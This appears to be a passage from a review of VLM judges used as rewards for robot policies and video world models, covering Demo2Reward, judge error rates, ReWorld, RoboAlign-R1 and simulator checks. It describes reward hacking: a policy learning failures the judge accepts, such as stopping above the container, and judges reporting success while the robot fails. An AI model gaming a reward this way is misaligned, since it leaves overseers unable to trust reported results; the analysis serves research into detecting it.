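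On demonstrations of the task, the judge declared success in 5.3% of the clips in which the nut was not yet on the peg, and in only 0.6% of those in which it was. Youden's J was therefore slightly negative, and finishing the task made a reward less likely. Even a false-success rate of 5% mattered here, because almost all the rewards were for false successes.

The researchers' remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the judge's instruction before the policy starts training. It needs a few demonstrations, three per task in simulation, with a label for each moment that says whether the task is done. The software cuts each demonstration off at every time step, which turns three recordings into a large set of finished and unfinished clips. A second VLM then gets the current instruction, a labeled demonstration, the judge's error rates and five clips that the judge got wrong, and writes a new instruction.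 The software tests this on the clips and keeps it if the following score rises:

score = share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

The small weight makes a false success count 100 times as much as a false failure. It also means that an instruction that makes the judge reject everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and once the search reaches such an instruction, it rarely finds a better one. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore run the 100-step search ten times and use the best result.

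The table shows the percentage of clips that the judge accepted as successes before and after the rewrite.

| Task | Finished, before | Finished, after | Unfinished, before | Unfinished, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a nut on a peg | 0.6 | 14.9 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0 | 41.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Put a can in its container | 100 | 68.8 | 26.1 | 0 |
| Put a square nut on a square peg | 33.3 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 0 |

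The zeros in the last column make the results look better than they are, because the search used these same clips. The demonstrations also all end in success, so the unfinished clips show early stages of good attempts. They don't show the mistakes a policy makes while it learns, such as dropping a nut or choosing the wrong object.

Most of the new instructions describe what a finished task looks like, such as a gray nut sitting fully on a red peg with no visible gap. Others are odd, such as one that calls a blue stick red, apparently because the judge misidentifies its color, and an alternative instruction for closing a box that requires the box to be off the table. The researchers warn that such instructions may stop working if the scene looks different during training.

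Still, policies trained with the new instructions did better. In these experiments, the judge gave one verdict at the end of each attempt. Across four tasks in the simulator MetaWorld, success rates rose by up to 40%, and on one task they nearly matched those of a policy trained on the true outcomes. When a real robot arm had to put a lid on a pot, its success rate after about 100 attempts was 20% higher than with the original instruction and on par with training on the true outcomes. On two of the simulated tasks, a larger VLM did not substantially help, and written explanations or the full video led to worse policies.

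### False successes and false failures

Suppose a policy succeeds in a share *s* of its attempts, and the judge accepts a share *a* of the successes and a share *b* of the failures. The average reward is

reward = b + s(a − b)

If the judge's errors are random, better policies get higher rewards whenever *a* is greater than *b*. Even the original judge for the can task meets this condition, with a reward of 0.26 + 0.74*s*.

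But a policy in training can learn to produce the failures that the judge accepts. Suppose the 26% are all attempts in which the gripper holds the can just above the container. A policy that always stops there gets the same full reward as one that always succeeds, and stopping early is easier to learn.

False failures withhold reward for correct behavior, but they don't reward mistakes. After the rewrite, the judge for the nut task accepts about one in seven clips in which the task is finished, so the policy learns slowly but in the right direction. False failures do serious damage when the judge rejects every success, as it did with the original instruction for the stick. If the judge always rejects one good way of doing the task, false failures can also steer the policy away from it.

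The most common type of error seems to depend on the judge. *SOLE-R1* (2026) compares the success rates that judges report with the true ones. General-purpose VLMs such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly through reward hacking, as in the training of video generators. They reported high success while the robot failed. The paper's own model, also called SOLE-R1 and built to reward robots, more often detected failure but gave rewards too flat or noisy to learn from. A single judge can also make both types of error. In *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel it belonged on, and 2 out of 5 to one that had opened a drawer as instructed.

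*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) compares false successes and false failures by deliberately adding them to a success detector. The detector here tells a planning VLM when to issue the next command, rather than training a policy. An error rate of 10% did no harm. At 30% and 50%, false successes hurt performance drastically because the planner moved on from unfinished steps, while false failures hurt it only moderately.

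The experiment probably understates the damage from false failures, as the paper acknowledges. Its errors were independent from one check to the next, so a detector that misses a finished step half the time would miss it five times in a row only 3% of the time. A real judge gets nearly the same frames at each check and may well repeat its mistake.

Some systems call the judge only for promising attempts. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) first filters out attempts that stray far from an expert's movements, which saves many calls. The remaining attempts include failures in which the robot moves almost exactly like the expert and only the object ends up in the wrong state. The judge is most likely to mistake these failures for successes, so its average accuracy may overstate how well it does on them.

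### Judges trained for robot video

Developers also use judges to train the world models themselves, which requires the judge to score video quality as well as the outcome. In *ROBOALIGN-R1*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained such a judge by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B on 10,000 scored videos, including deliberately degraded real recordings and the output of video generators. The judge gives up to ten points across six criteria, including whether the robot follows the instruction, whether the task succeeds and whether contact looks real.

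This judge takes 2.8 seconds per video, which is too slow for training, so a much smaller model that takes about 20 milliseconds is trained to imitate its scores and supplies the reward for GRPO. As the world model changes, the large judge scores new videos and the small one trains on them, to limit reward hacking. Training with this reward raised the world model's score from 8.09 to 8.52, but those scores also come from the large judge, so part of the gain may reflect its biases. In a small blind study, though, people preferred the resulting videos to those of the strongest rival 67% of the time, with 10% ties.

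Wu and colleagues compared the judge with eight others on 50 videos that people had scored. Each judge got the first frame and eight sampled frames. The fine-tuned judge put 87.6% of all possible pairs of videos in the same order as people did. The figure was 73.8% for GPT-4.1, the best of the others, and 62.4% for the model before fine-tuning.

The test favors the fine-tuned judge. The 50 test videos come from the same two kinds of source as the training data, and half of them are artificial degradations, which a judge can learn to recognize from traces the procedure leaves. The models it was compared with are mostly from 2024 and 2025. The researchers point out that eight frames may miss a momentary contact. By the sampling formula, a contact lasting a tenth of a second in a four-second video has a 20% chance of appearing in a sampled frame. The researchers have not yet tested whether the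 better world model leads to better robot policies.

In *ReWorld*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 235,000 pairs of robot videos, annotated by GPT-4o instead of people. The model has separate scoring heads for physics, the robot's movement, task completion and visual quality. To keep the four scores distinct, the researchers chose pairs that differed clearly in one score and little in the others. On 300 videos annotated by five experts, the model's overall accuracy was 85.3%. Its accuracy was lowest for physics, at 79.1%.

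Both the training and test videos come from RH20T, a collection of real robot recordings. Real recordings can't break the laws of physics, so it's unclear what the physics head learned from them. The 85.3% therefore doesn't show how well the model detects physical errors in generated video, such as a gripper passing through a cup.

Training the generator Cosmos on this reward raised its score on the paper's own benchmark from 54.4 to 61.9 out of 100. GPT-4o scores the benchmark as well, so a defect it overlooks might lower neither the reward nor the benchmark score. Peng and colleagues also report mixed results on measures that don't involve GPT-4o. Fréchet Video Distance improved from 240 to 190, but two measures of similarity to the real video got slightly worse.

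### Three judges with the same frames

Using several judges doesn't help much if they all get the same evidence. In October, a team that shares members with the RoboAlign-R1 team published *Remembering What Matters for Long-Horizon Robotic World Models* (Wu, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a study of world models that generate long videos. Their method, ReCAP, keeps the opening scene and the six most recent steps in the model's memory and drops the rest. Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and GPT-5.5 scored 200 pairs of videos made with and without ReCAP on four criteria. Each judge's average scores favored ReCAP on all four.

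These 12 results are not separate pieces of evidence, so they can't be treated like 12 fair coin flips, which have a 1 in 4,096 chance of all landing heads. The three judges got the same 16 frames and scoring rubric, and Wu and colleagues warn that their errors may be correlated. For example, if an object vanishes between two sampled frames, all three judges miss it.

They also warn that sparse frames can miss a task that the robot completes late. The longest video has 113 frames, and the judges don't receive the last seven. If the gripper releases the object only in those frames, the task looks unfinished.

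People compared 80 of the pairs and preferred ReCAP in 42, the older method in 24 and neither in 14. The judges agreed with the human majority on 66% to 73% of the pairs. Always answering "ReCAP" would have agreed on 53%. A revised procedure included the first and last frames, allowed equal scores and halved a penalty for motionless robots. It raised agreement to between 73% and 78%, and every judge still favored ReCAP overall.

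### Measurements that don't depend on the video

A simulator stores the position of every object, so researchers can use it to check whether the judge was right. *CriticHack* (2026) trains robot policies on visual reward models and then compares the outcomes with this record. In one task, the robot has to open the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. If it instead opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm further, the attempt counts as a wrong-object failure, however convincing the video looks. *CriticHack* also trains the same starting policy on success or failure as measured in the simulator, with the same algorithm and budget. If only that policy learns the task, the reward model is at fault, not the training method.

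On a real robot, sensors can do part of the work of judging success. For the lid and pot task, Gumbsch and colleagues counted an attempt as a true success if the gripper came within 2.5 cm of the target horizontally and 3.5 cm vertically. This test doesn't depend on lighting or camera angle, but it would accept an attempt in which the robot dropped the lid on the way, because it measures the position of the gripper and not the lid. A force sensor could help determine whether a peg has made contact, which is what VLMs judge worst. Four of the sources in *FailBench* recorded force or sound, but Navasardyan and colleagues gave the judges only images and instructions.

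A generated video of a robot opening a drawer has no physical or simulated drawer behind it to measure. Software can track the drawer through the frames, but it works from the same pixels as the judge. With a world model, researchers can run the same actions in a simulator or on a robot and compare the outcomes, as Quevedo and colleagues did with LIBERO. This comparison tests the video and the judge together, but only for actions that someone has run. A text-to-video clip of a hand pouring water has no real counterpart, so the only way to check a judge's verdict on the number of fingers is to look at the frames again.
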